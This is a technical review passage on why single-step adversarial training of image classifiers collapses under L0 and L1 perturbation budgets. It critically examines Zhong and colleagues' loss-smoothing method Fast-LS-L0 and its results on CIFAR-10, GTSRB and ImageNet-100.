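| Fast-BAT | Accounts for the attack's dependence on the weights | 14.1% |
| NuAT | Penalizes changes in the network's scores under attack | 51.9% |
| 20-step sTRADES, for comparison | Uses a multi-step attack | 61.7% |

GradAlign's failure makes sense given the size of a single-pixel change. Under the usual L-infinity budget, each colour value moves by at most 8/255, so a linear estimate of the loss only has to hold over a short distance. Under an L0 budget, a pixel can go from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves a bound on the error of the linear estimate for such a change. The network's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's colours, v the change to those colours and Δm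 the resulting change in the margin, then

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2.

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ limits how quickly the gradient changes as that pixel's colours change. For an RGB image the bound is 1.5λ. The estimate is certain to have the right direction only if it predicts a change larger than this. A smaller L0 budget doesn't reduce this bound, because each perturbed pixel can still change by the full amount. A penalty that keeps the gradient stable close to the image may therefore do little at the distances that matter in L0 training.

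The swings in clean accuracy suggest that the network changes too quickly for old perturbations to stay useful. This would limit how much ATTA can improve its choice of locations by accumulating attack steps over several epochs. N-AAER penalizes perturbations that lower the loss, one of the visible symptoms of the collapse, but still reaches only 0.1%.

Zhong and colleagues report no results for two methods that would test the magnitude explanation more directly, although they list both among the remedies that do not work for L0. One adapts the attack's step size to each image. The other, by Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), checks shorter perturbations along the attack direction. Without these results, Zhong and colleagues' claim that correcting magnitudes cannot help depends mostly on the scaling test. They also report no L0 results for Fast-EG-L1 or NCAT, the most successful single-step methods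 for L1.

NuAT is the clear exception, though it remains almost ten points below 20-step sTRADES. Like sTRADES, it applies the label loss to clean images and compares the network's whole output before and after the attack, instead of requiring one correct label for the attacked image. Using the label loss on clean images does not explain NuAT's success by itself, since a weighted mix of the label losses on clean and attacked images reached only 2.6%.

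### Larger training budgets

A training budget of 120 pixels, six times the test budget of 20, lets the attack change about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image. Zhong and colleagues found that perturbations made with larger budgets included more of the pixels that sAA chose when limited to 20.

Part of this gain comes from choosing more pixels. An attack that picked 20 pixels at random would include an average of 0.4 of the 20 that sAA chose, and one that picked 120 would include 2.3. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training attack in this comparison took one step or 20, so the benefit for single-step training is uncertain.

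Single-step sAT was still not robust, despite any gain in coverage. Accuracy under sAA was 0.0% at all three training budgets, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% at 20 pixels to 70.2% at 40 and 32.5% at 120. The 20-step version kept 84.5% clean accuracy, so training with large L0 perturbations does not have to reduce clean accuracy this much. The exact figure of 32.5% may depend on when the run ended, because clean accuracy fluctuates so much in single-step training.

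In L1 training, by contrast, doubling the budget raised Fast-EG-L1's robust accuracy by about twelve points. But *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that larger budgets did not help FGSM, another single-step method outside L0, because training collapsed with or without a random start.

The training budget mattered much less once Zhong and colleagues had stabilized single-step training with soft labels, the sTRADES loss and added noise. No run collapsed, and robust accuracy was 61.4% with a training budget of 20 pixels, 62.1% with 40 and 63.0% with 120. This 1.6-point gain is small compared with the rise from 0.0% to 61.4% that came with stabilization at 20 pixels. Stable single-step training therefore does not require wider coverage of the image, although the stabilized networks may also have helped the attack find better pixels.

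## Why do L1 and L0 budgets destabilise training more than L-infinity?

Sparse coordinate steps in L1 training and badly chosen pixels in L0 training are both faults in the attack. Zhong and colleagues argue that L0 training also has a rough loss surface, which makes a weak attack more harmful. A slight change in the network's weights can abruptly change the loss on attacked images, so gradient descent works poorly. Part of their argument also applies to L1 budgets, though there is less evidence for this.

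### A small weight change can move the worst perturbation

Suppose a network has a single weight θ and the attacker may change one of two pixels. Changing the left pixel gives a loss of 2 + θ, and changing the right gives 2 − θ. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the loss under attack is 2 + |θ|. At θ = 0.01 the attacker changes the left pixel and the slope of the loss is +1, while at θ = −0.01 the attacker changes the right pixel and the slope is −1. The loss is the same at both points, but gradient descent moves the weight in opposite directions.

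Zhong and colleagues study the same effect in a general network. Let fᵢ(x, θ) be the score for class i, let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the weights, and let F(θ) be the adversarial loss, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of the image x can cause. They assume that four constants a, b, r and s limit how fast the scores and their gradients change:

- |fᵢ(x, θ₁) − fᵢ(x, θ₂)| ≤ a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖
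- |fᵢ(x₁, θ) − fᵢ(x₂, θ)| ≤ b‖x₁ − x₂‖
- ‖∇fᵢ(x, θ₁) − ∇fᵢ(x, θ₂)‖ ≤ r‖θ₁ − θ₂‖
- ‖∇fᵢ(x₁, θ) − ∇fᵢ(x₂, θ)‖ ≤ s‖x₁ − x₂‖

From these assumptions they prove two results about the adversarial loss. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the weights θ₁ and θ₂, then

|F(θ₁) − F(θ₂)| ≤ 2a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

‖∇F(θ₁) − ∇F(θ₂)‖ ≤ r‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + s‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4a.

The first inequality implies that the adversarial loss has no jumps, but the second allows jumps in its gradient. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the term with r vanishes, but s‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4a can remain because the worst perturbation may still switch from one part of the image to another. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the jump can be larger when allowed perturbations can lie farther apart. For ReLU networks, whose own gradients jump, they add two more constants to the bound. Their CIFAR-10 networks use softplus, which is smooth.

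The second inequality is too loose to support this conclusion. The gradient of each score has length at most a. The gradient of the loss is a weighted average of these gradients minus the one for the correct class, so its length is at most 2a. Two such gradients can therefore differ by at most 4a, however far apart the perturbations are, and this limit is at least as tight as the lemma's.

A more careful calculation from the same assumptions gives a bound that depends on the distance between the perturbations. For a negligible change in the weights, the gradient jumps by at most (2s + ab)‖δ₁ − δ₂‖, and never by more than 4a. It therefore can't jump far if all allowed perturbations are close together. Perturbations that are far apart allow a jump of up to 4a but don't guarantee a large one.

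### How far apart can two perturbations be?

On CIFAR-10, the calculation uses the common training budgets of 360 features for L0, 24 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Under the box constraint, two perturbations can differ by at most 1 in any feature.

Two L0 perturbations can change different sets of 360 features by a full unit each, so they differ by 1 in 720 features and their L2 distance is √720, or about 26.8. Two L1 perturbations can differ by at most 48 in total. Their L2 distance is greatest when 48 features differ by 1, which gives √48, or about 6.9. Under L-infinity, all 3,072 features can differ by 16/255, for a distance of about 3.5. Two opposite L2 perturbations are 1.0 apart.

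The assumptions can use other measures of distance, and the choice affects the ranking:

| Training budget | Largest L1 distance | Largest L2 distance | Largest L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 360 features | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| L1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
| L2, 0.5 | 55.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 192.8 | 3.5 | 0.063 |

The appendix to Zhong and colleagues' paper gives general formulas but calculates only the L1 distances. It lists 24 for the L1 budget instead of the 48 its own formula gives, and 1 for the L2 budget instead of the correct √3,072 (about 55.4). Neither error changes L0's rank among the L1 distances. In L-infinity distance, however, the L0 limit ties with the L1 and L2 limits, although Zhong and colleagues state that it is significantly larger than the others in every norm.

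The choice of norm matters more for L1 training. The L1 budget allows twice the distance of the L-infinity budget when measured in L2, but only a quarter of it when measured in L1. The constants b and s also depend on the norm, and nobody knows them for a real network. The argument therefore can't establish that L1 training should be rougher than L-infinity training.

The size of the budget matters too. If an attacker may change only one pixel (three features), two perturbations are at most √6, or about 2.4, apart in L2 distance, which is less than the limit for L1 or L-infinity. If this distance determined how smooth training is, one-pixel training would be smoother than either.

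### The measured loss surfaces

Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the adversarial loss using its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in the directions where it curves most. They estimated the ten largest for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 training images. These eigenvalues grew as the L0 training budget rose from 1 pixel to 20, 40 and 120. Even the network trained with a one-pixel budget had larger eigenvalues than the networks trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations.

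They also moved the weights a short way along the two directions of greatest curvature and plotted the loss. Separately, they compared the weight gradients from a single-step attack and a strong multi-step attack. The table gives the approximate range of losses marked on each plot and the average L2 distance between the two gradients.

| Training budget | Training method | Range of plotted losses | Distance between gradients |
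|---|---|---|---|
| L0, one pixel | Single-step sAT | 20 to 60 | 15.8 |
| L1, 24 | Fast-EG-L1 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.00091 |
| L2, 0.5 | Single-step PGD | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.00036 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | GradAlign | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.00067 |

A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a loss of 60 means the L0 network is extremely confident in a wrong answer. The gradient distance for L0 is more than 17,000 times that for L1. The L1 plot covers about eight times the range of the L-infinity plot, which is the most direct sign here that L1 training has a rougher loss than L-infinity training.

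### Roughness could be a result of collapse

The training methods in the table make the comparison unfair, because Fast-EG-L1 and GradAlign are both remedies for catastrophic overfitting and the L0 networks were trained without one. Zhong and colleagues note that only the L0 networks collapsed, and they count this as evidence that roughness and collapse occur together. But it also means that they compared collapsed networks with networks that had not collapsed.

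Collapse may itself make the loss rougher, since the curvature with respect to the image rose sharply when Sriramanan and colleagues' L1 training collapsed. The large gradient distance for L0 has a similar explanation, because a collapsed network resists only the single-step attack, so the two attacks produce very different weight updates. An L-infinity network that had collapsed under plain FGSM would have been a better comparison.

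L0 networks that did not collapse help to separate the two. Another set of plots covers single-step sTRADES with a training budget of 120 pixels, in the version whose attack maximizes the difference between the clean and attacked predictions. Its loss still ranged from about 10 to 50, although the network reached 55.4% robust accuracy. L0 training can therefore have a rough loss without collapsing, which makes it less likely that the roughness is only an after-effect of collapse. It also means that a rough loss doesn't always make training collapse. The loss values aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the sTRADES loss includes a penalty with a weight of 6.

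Curvature also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving the weights of a layer followed by a normalization layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights. Zhong and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. Differences in weight scale could partly explain smaller gaps in curvature, such as the one between L1 and L-infinity, but they would have to be large to produce a gap of several orders of magnitude.

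In their preprint, Zhong and colleagues conclude from comparing norms that the rough loss aggravates the collapse. At the same point in the conference version, they describe only a strong correlation, although the introduction still makes the causal claim. Describing it as a correlation fits the evidence better.

### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

An experiment with early stopping, which ends each attack once it succeeds, comes closer to testing cause and effect. Without early stopping, 20-step sAT collapsed at a training budget of 40 pixels. Zhong and colleagues also found that the gradients of the loss became far larger without it. At a budget of 120 pixels, training without early stopping diverged.

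A perturbation that only just succeeds leaves the correct class scoring slightly below the predicted one, so the loss is moderate. Continuing the attack can push the loss much higher. Stopping early therefore keeps extreme losses out of training, which could explain both the smaller gradients and the stability.

However, the rule also weakens the training perturbations and adapts their strength to each image, much as a gradually growing budget would. Either effect could prevent a collapse even if the loss were no smoother. Isolating the effect of smoothness would require an experiment that changes only the loss and keeps the perturbations the same. Even with early stopping, accuracy under sAA fluctuated considerably during training.

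The experiment also shows a gap between theory and practice. Both inequalities describe the worst perturbation, but the successful attack deliberately stops short of it. A single-step attack falls short unintentionally, and its loss could behave worse than the theory allows. The proof that the loss has no jumps assumes that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. When the worst perturbation switches from one to another, both cause the same loss. A single-step L0 attack may instead swap one pixel for another that does much less damage, so the loss can jump.

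Coordinate steps in L1 training have the same weakness, since a tiny change in the gradient can replace one selected feature with another. The Euclidean step in Fast-EG-L1 doesn't, because its perturbation changes continuously with the gradient unless the gradient is zero. FGSM has a milder form of the weakness. When a feature's gradient changes sign, its perturbation flips between +8/255 and −8/255, but this moves the feature by only 0.06, compared with as much as 1 for each colour value of a swapped pixel. This difference would explain why L0 and coordinate-step L1 training are less stable than L-infinity training in the results. Zhong and colleagues don't test this explanation experimentally, and it can't be complete, because FGSM training collapses too.

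Another result is evidence against distance being the main factor. Zhong and colleagues exclude training with added noise from their plots of the stabilized networks because, they say, noise allows the worst perturbations to lie farther apart. By their argument, the noise should make training less stable. Yet adding it to the simpler version of single-step sTRADES, whose attack maximizes the label loss, raised robust accuracy from 31.0% to 46.9%.

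### Are the perturbations simply too long?

The usual budgets also differ in how far they let an attacker move an image. The longest perturbation has an L2 length of about 7.7 for 20 pixels, 3.5 for an L1 budget of 12, 1.7 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 0.5 for the usual L2 budget. Training is least stable under L0, and L1 is more prone to collapse than L2 or L-infinity, so difficulty roughly increases with length. A linear estimate of the loss is less reliable over a longer distance.

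Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested whether the length of the perturbations alone causes the collapse. They ran L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 with FGSM as the attack and varied only the step size. With a step of 5/255, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.03, and the network reached 36.38% robust accuracy. With a step of 6/255, the average length rose to 1.25 and robust accuracy fell to 0.11%.

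They then produced perturbations with a random start and a shorter step, and stretched them to the same L2 length as full FGSM perturbations, about 1.67. With a step of 6/255 before stretching, training didn't collapse and robust accuracy was 36.4%. With a step of 8/255, robust accuracy ended at 10.09%. The perturbations from shorter steps pointed more in the random starting direction and less along the sign of the gradient.

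The direction of a perturbation therefore matters as well as its length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also rejected two other explanations: that training perturbations must take values throughout the allowed range, and that greater variety is enough to prevent collapse. They concluded that none of the three hypotheses fully explains the collapse.

### Concentrated gradients as a rival explanation

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look for the cause in the gradient with respect to the image. They argue that training collapses when a few features dominate this gradient and the attack still changes every feature by the same amount. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, which estimates how many features contribute to the gradient w:

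PR₁ = (‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂)².

For the earlier four-pixel gradient (1, −2, 2, 4), the L1 norm is 9 and the L2 norm is 5, so PR₁ is 81/25 = 3.24. It would be 4 if all four entries had the same size and 1 if only one were nonzero. With d features, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d), which is 0.9 here. It would approach 0.5 if one entry were much larger than the rest, and most of the perturbation would then fall on features that hardly affect the loss.

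As noted earlier, their attack adapts its norm to the concentration of each image's gradient. The steepest step under an Lp budget ε changes feature i by

δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At q = 2 this is the L2 step, and as q approaches 1 it becomes FGSM. When the gradient is concentrated, the method raises q, which lowers p and brings the step closer to the gradient's direction. The calculation needs only a few statistics of the gradient, so it adds almost no compute to FGSM.

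Results with fixed values of p support choosing p adaptively. On CIFAR-10, training at p = 2 or 4 was stable but produced models that were not very robust, while training at p = 32 and above started well and then collapsed. On CIFAR-100, the collapse began at p = 16. The adaptive version did not collapse in the reported experiments, including runs of 200 epochs. On ImageNet at 6/255, it reached 19.79% robust accuracy, compared with 0.08% for FGSM and 17.12% for N-FGSM.

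The participation ratio dropped sharply when training collapsed in a CIFAR-10 run with a wide ResNet. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show which came first, since a collapse might itself concentrate the gradient. The adaptive method's success doesn't show that concentration causes collapse either, because lowering p also shortens the perturbation. At 8/255, the longest possible L2 length is 1.74 for FGSM, 1.35 for p = 32 and 1.05 for p = 16. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's FGSM training was stable at a length of 1.03 and collapsed at 1.25, so length might account for much of the effect of p. This comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differed.

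All of this concerns training against L-infinity attacks. The theory covers p from 2 upwards, and Mehouachi and Jabari leave p between 1 and 2 for future work. Their comparison with L2 training used an L2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5, so it is weak evidence that L2 training is inherently stable.

The account makes the wrong prediction when applied directly to L1. A coordinate step follows the gradient more closely when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates, and least closely when it is spread evenly over the image.

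The angle between the attack step and the gradient may be a more general explanation. If the 3,072 gradient values follow a normal distribution, the cosine of this angle is about 0.80 for FGSM, about 0.76 for the Fast-EG-L1 step at a training budget of 24, and only 0.29 for a coordinate step that moves 31 features equally. These values are consistent with the stability of Fast-EG-L1 and the collapse of coordinate-step training. But the angle of a single step can't explain why 20-step L0 training collapses without early stopping.

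### Is part of the difficulty statistical?

L0 training could also be hard because a network needs more images to learn a rule that stays accurate whichever pixels are changed. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) studies this question for a much simpler classifier, which multiplies each of the d features by a weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. The sign of the sum decides between two classes. Discarding the extremes limits what an attacker gains by changing k features, even if the attacker can set them to any value.

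Earlier work had shown that this design can, in principle, withstand L0 attacks. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) studied data in which each class follows a normal distribution. For such data with independent features, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) proves that truncation combined with adversarial training comes close to the lowest possible robust error as the number of features grows. Both results concern a known distribution, but real training has only a finite sample of images.

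Delgosha and colleagues remove the assumption about the distribution. Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest error under a perfect attack on n examples. With probability at least 1 − η, their robust error on new data exceeds that of the best truncated classifier by at most

C√(d · log(en[(d choose 2k) + (d choose 2)]/d) / n) + 5√(2 log(8/η) / n),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and C is an unspecified constant. The binomial coefficient (d choose 2k) counts the ways to choose 2k features out of d, and it is how the budget enters the bound.

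The proof counts how many patterns of correct and incorrect answers the classifiers can produce on n examples under attack. Sorting and discarding make these patterns hard to count, so Delgosha and colleagues express the sign of the truncated sum through a finite number of ordinary weighted sums, for which such counts are known. They treat the attack separately by studying how far it can move the truncated sum. For a fixed budget, the excess error falls to zero as the number of examples grows.

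For a problem the size of CIFAR-10, the bound gives no useful guarantee. With d = 3,072, k = 60 and n = 50,000, the first term is about 5.6 times C, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. If C were 1, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 160 million examples. The bound grows with the budget, since the term is only about 1.1 times C when k = 1. But an upper bound doesn't show that more data is necessary, and the paper has no matching result for L-infinity.

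Limited training data is not a plausible cause of the collapse, although it may lower the robust accuracy that stable L0 training can reach. Single-step sAT and 20-step sTRADES train on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but only sAT collapses. In Croce and Hein's L1 experiment, robust accuracy collapsed on the training images as well as the test images, whereas a shortage of data would mainly hurt accuracy on new images.

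## How much does smoothing the loss recover in L0 training?

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss of L0 training in two ways. Soft labels spread the training target over several classes, and a mixed loss combines the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones. Together with added noise, these methods raise the robust accuracy of single-step training on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 63.0% under sAA at 20 pixels. They prove that each method makes the loss smoother, but the proven effects are too small to explain this gain.

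### A hard and a soft label on the same image

The label loss is −Σ yᵢ ln hᵢ, where yᵢ is the label's weight on class i and hᵢ is the network's predicted probability for that class. A hard label puts weight 1 on the correct class.

Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats, dogs or trucks, and is given an attacked picture of a cat. It assigns the three classes probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. A small change in its weights then shifts these to 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10.

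| Label | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1, 0, 0) | 2.30 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Soft (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.89 | 3.48 | 1.59 |

The loss rises less with the soft label because only 70% of the label's weight is on the class whose probability fell.

The proof generalizes this example. For hard labels, the adversarial loss F satisfies |F(θ₁) − F(θ₂)| ≤ 2a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, where a limits how fast the class scores change with the model parameters. Suppose θ₂ gives the lower loss, and let Y be the label's total weight on the classes that become more probable under θ₂. The bound is then 2aY‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Y can be 1 for a hard label but is always less than 1 for a soft label, because a soft label gives every class some weight and the probabilities cannot all rise together.

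This is a weak guarantee. The only class that doesn't become more probable may be the one with the smallest entry in the label, so across all weight changes the bound falls only by that fraction. With ten classes the smallest entry is at most 0.1, so the reduction guaranteed by soft labels is at most 10%.

Label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution over the classes, is the simplest way to get this reduction. For a given weight on the correct class, it makes the smallest entry in the label vector as large as possible. But Zhong and colleagues measured 0.0% robust accuracy for single-step L0 training with tuned label smoothing, so the proven reduction is evidently not enough to prevent the collapse.

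### Mixing in the clean loss

The mixed loss is (1 − α)L(θ, x, y) + αF(θ), with α = 0.75 in the experiments. The bound on how far its gradient can change is

r‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + αs‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 2(1 + α)a,

compared with r‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + s‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4a for the adversarial loss alone. At α = 0.75, the distance between the worst perturbations counts for a quarter less, and the last term falls from 4a to 3.5a.

When the worst perturbation switches from one set of pixels to another, the clean image stays the same, so only the adversarial part of the gradient jumps, and the jump shrinks by the factor α. Multiplying the adversarial loss by 0.75 and leaving out the clean loss would shrink the jump just as much. The clean loss adds a steady gradient that doesn't depend on the attack, which may matter more than the smaller jumps.

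A lower α makes the loss even smoother, but Zhong and colleagues point out in their preprint that it also gives attacked images less influence on training.

### Labels from past predictions

Self-adaptive training gives each image its own soft label. Lang Huang, Chao Zhang and Hongyang Zhang introduced the method in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), partly to correct wrong labels in training data. Each image has a target t, which starts as its ordinary label. After a waiting period, the target moves slightly toward the network's current prediction p every time the image comes up:

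t ← 0.9t + 0.1p.

The waiting period excludes the inaccurate predictions of early training, and the moving average evens out predictions that vary between epochs. The loss also weights each image by the largest entry of its target, so images with uncertain targets count for less.

If the network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a cat every time, the target after ten updates is (0.740, 0.195, 0.065). Zhong and colleagues start the updates halfway through training, which leaves 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. Over those epochs, the original label's share of the target shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so by the end the network is learning almost entirely from its own earlier predictions.

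Self-adaptive labels may succeed where label smoothing fails because they move toward the network's prediction when the network stays unsure about an image. The gradient of the label loss with respect to the weights has length at most a Σ|hᵢ − yᵢ|, so it is small when the label is close to the prediction. A smoothed label stays fixed and keeps pulling the prediction toward the original class just as strongly. Zhong and colleagues do not test this explanation or separate the effect of the labels from that of the image weights.

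### The combined method

Fast-LS-L0, short for Fast Loss Smoothing, adds self-adaptive labels and noise to single-step sTRADES. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Fetch the images and their current targets t.
2. Add noise by changing random pixels in each image, up to twice the training budget. This is a sparse version of the noise in N-FGSM.
3. Attack each noisy image with one step of Sparse-PGD. One version of the method maximizes the label loss, with t as the label. The other maximizes the difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack.
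4. Compute the prediction p for each noisy image. In the second half of training, use it to update t.
5. Set each image's weight w to the largest entry of t.
6. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss below.

Σ wᵢL(θ, xᵢ, tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ + 6 × the average of D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the noisy image, qᵢ is the prediction for its attacked version, and D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the classes, is zero when the two predictions agree. The second term, the sTRADES penalty, treats the prediction for the unattacked image as a soft label for the attacked one, so sTRADES already contains a form of both smoothing devices.

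With a training budget of 120 pixels, the noise can change 240 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels and the attack can change another 120, about a third of the image in total.

### Which ingredient stops the collapse?

Zhong and colleagues tested the components separately and together. The table gives the robust accuracy under sAA, with a 20-pixel budget, of a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step adversarial training.

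| Added to training | sAT | Mixed loss | sTRADES, attack on label loss | sTRADES, attack on prediction difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Soft labels stop the collapse. Self-adaptive labels raise plain sAT to 29.3%, while the mixed loss and noise each leave it near zero. These labels stay hard for the first 50 epochs, when single-step sAT is already unstable, so they can apparently stabilize a run after instability has begun.

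The plain mixed loss helps little once training uses soft labels. It adds one point to sAT with self-adaptive labels, but lowers the result by 4.6 points if training also uses noise. In the conference version, Zhong and colleagues credit the combination of soft labels and the mixed loss with eliminating the collapse. In their preprint, they give soft labels the larger role, which fits the table better.

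sTRADES with self-adaptive labels reaches 61.4%, twice as much as the mixed loss with the same labels. Both losses have a clean and an adversarial part. The gain must come from how sTRADES treats attacked images, either because it compares two predictions for the same image or because it gives the adversarial part more weight.

Noise mainly improves accuracy, by 14.5 points on sAT with self-adaptive labels but only 1.6 on the corresponding version of sTRADES. The distinction isn't entirely clear, since noise and the mixed loss together reach 17.5% without soft labels.

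In plain single-step sTRADES, attacking the prediction difference works better than attacking the label loss, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to better adversarial examples. This advantage disappears with self-adaptive labels. Late in training, the targets are close to the network's own predictions, so the two attacks may have nearly the same objective. But when Zhong and colleagues used hard labels in the attack and soft labels only in the weight update, robust accuracy was still 62.6%. The soft labels must therefore help mainly through the weight update. Attacking the label loss also requires less computation, adding 25% to that of single-step sAT instead of 50%.

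### Is the loss actually smoother?

Zhong and colleagues repeated their curvature measurements on the stabilized networks, without noise. sTRADES had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues than sAT, and self-adaptive labels barely changed them. However, these labels reduced the range of losses near the trained weights. For sTRADES with the attack on the label loss, the range went from about 10–40 to about 5–15. Zhong and colleagues interpreted these results as consistent with the theory that soft labels limit how fast the loss changes and mixing limits how fast its gradient changes.

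The range of losses shrank, as the proof predicts, but by about two thirds, far more than the 10% the proof guarantees. Smoothness also does not predict robustness in one important case. The two plain versions of sTRADES have almost the same eigenvalues and similar ranges of losses, yet one is 24 points more robust.

Other smoothing methods give mixed evidence. Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights, which is the most direct way to smooth the loss in this sense. In the preprint, it raised Fast-LS-L0 from 63.0% to 65.2% but required more computation. Averaging the weights over training, also meant to smooth the loss, lowered Fast-LS-L0 to 59.1%, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to too much smoothing. AdvLC, which penalizes differences in the network's scores, reached 59.6% without self-adaptive labels.

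Self-adaptive labels and noise also help two remedies that had failed against the L0 collapse, raising ATTA from 0.0% to 54.7% and GradAlign from 0.0% to 34.4%. sAT with the same additions reaches 43.8%, so reusing old perturbations, as ATTA does, seems to help once training is stable, while GradAlign's penalty seems to hurt.

Fast-LS-L0 is fairly insensitive to its settings. Starting the label updates at epoch 30 instead of 50 lowers robust accuracy to 60.2%, and reducing the penalty weight from 6 to 1 lowers it to 58.7%. The moving average matters most. Robust accuracy falls to 55.4% if each update keeps only half of the old target instead of 90%, so averaging over many past predictions helps.

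### Comparison with 20-step training

The same additions also improve 20-step training, which is therefore the fairer comparison. The table includes accuracy under Sparse-RS, the random search in sAA.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | Sparse-RS alone | sAA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| With self-adaptive labels | 80.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 5 h 24 min |
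| With self-adaptive labels and noise | 80.8% | 61.1% | 61.0% | about 5.5 h |
| 20-step sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| With self-adaptive labels and noise | 82.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Fast-LS-L0, attack on label loss | 82.5% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 50 min |

Fast-LS-L0 comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step network in less than a sixth of the time. Without the additions, the gap was almost 31 points. Zhong and colleagues compare only one step with 20, so it is unclear whether two or three steps would close the remaining gap.

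Self-adaptive labels raise the robust accuracy of 20-step sAT by 19.3 points, so they help multi-step as well as single-step training, but they lower clean accuracy by 4.1 points. For 20-step sTRADES, the two additions raise robust accuracy by 3.8 points and lower clean accuracy by 7.6 points. Someone who cares about ordinary images as well as attacked ones might reasonably prefer plain 20-step sTRADES. Fast-LS-L0 is slightly more robust than plain 20-step sTRADES but 7.3 points less accurate on clean images.

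The gap in robust accuracy between one-step and 20-step training is larger than the variation between runs. Over three random seeds, Fast-LS-L0 averaged 63.0% and 20-step sTRADES with the additions averaged 65.5%, each with a reported spread of 0.7 points. The other version of Fast-LS-L0, which uses a different attack loss, averaged 62.1%, too close to 63.0% to tell which loss is better.

### Other datasets, networks and norms

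The remaining gap is larger on some other datasets. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, which Zhong and colleagues shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. The Fast-LS-L0 rows are for the attack on the label loss.

| Dataset and test budget | Training | Clean | Sparse-RS alone | sAA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 5 h 10 min |
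| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 63.8% | 55.6% | 55.3% | 5 h 40 min |
| | Fast-LS-L0 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 1 h 5 min |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 84.8% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 359 h |
| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 82.4% | 78.2% | 77.8% | 360 h |
| | Fast-LS-L0 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 44 h |
| GTSRB, 12 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 97.8% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 1 h 6 min |
| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 95.6% | 75.4% | 75.2% | 1 h 7 min |
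| | Fast-LS-L0 | 97.8% | 75.2% | 63.2% | 7 min |

On ImageNet-100, where saving time matters most, Fast-LS-L0 is less robust than even plain 20-step sTRADES. The largest gap, 12 points, is on GTSRB. Attacking the prediction difference raises Fast-LS-L0 to 67.8% there, but 20-step sAT with both additions reaches 77.6%. The GTSRB figures come from only 500 test images, so their sampling error is about plus or minus four points.

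Network architecture can matter more than the additions. On CIFAR-10, plain single-step sTRADES reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a small ConvNeXt, well above any PreAct ResNet-18 result, and Fast-LS-L0 raised this to 78.6%. With a small Swin Transformer, the two methods reached 43.2% and 58.9%. Zhong and colleagues used each architecture's own training settings. They report no 20-step results for either network, so the gap between single-step and 20-step results is unknown for both.

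Smoothing helps less under the other norms. Zhong and colleagues added their method to Fast-EG-L1 and GradAlign, which already prevent the collapse under those norms. Robust accuracy at the usual test budgets rose from 45.4% to 49.2% for L1, from 60.2% to 63.1% for L2 and from 39.4% to 42.4% for L-infinity. The improved L1 figure is still below the 50.27% that Jiang and colleagues reported for Fast-EG-L1 alone, possibly because the training setups differed.

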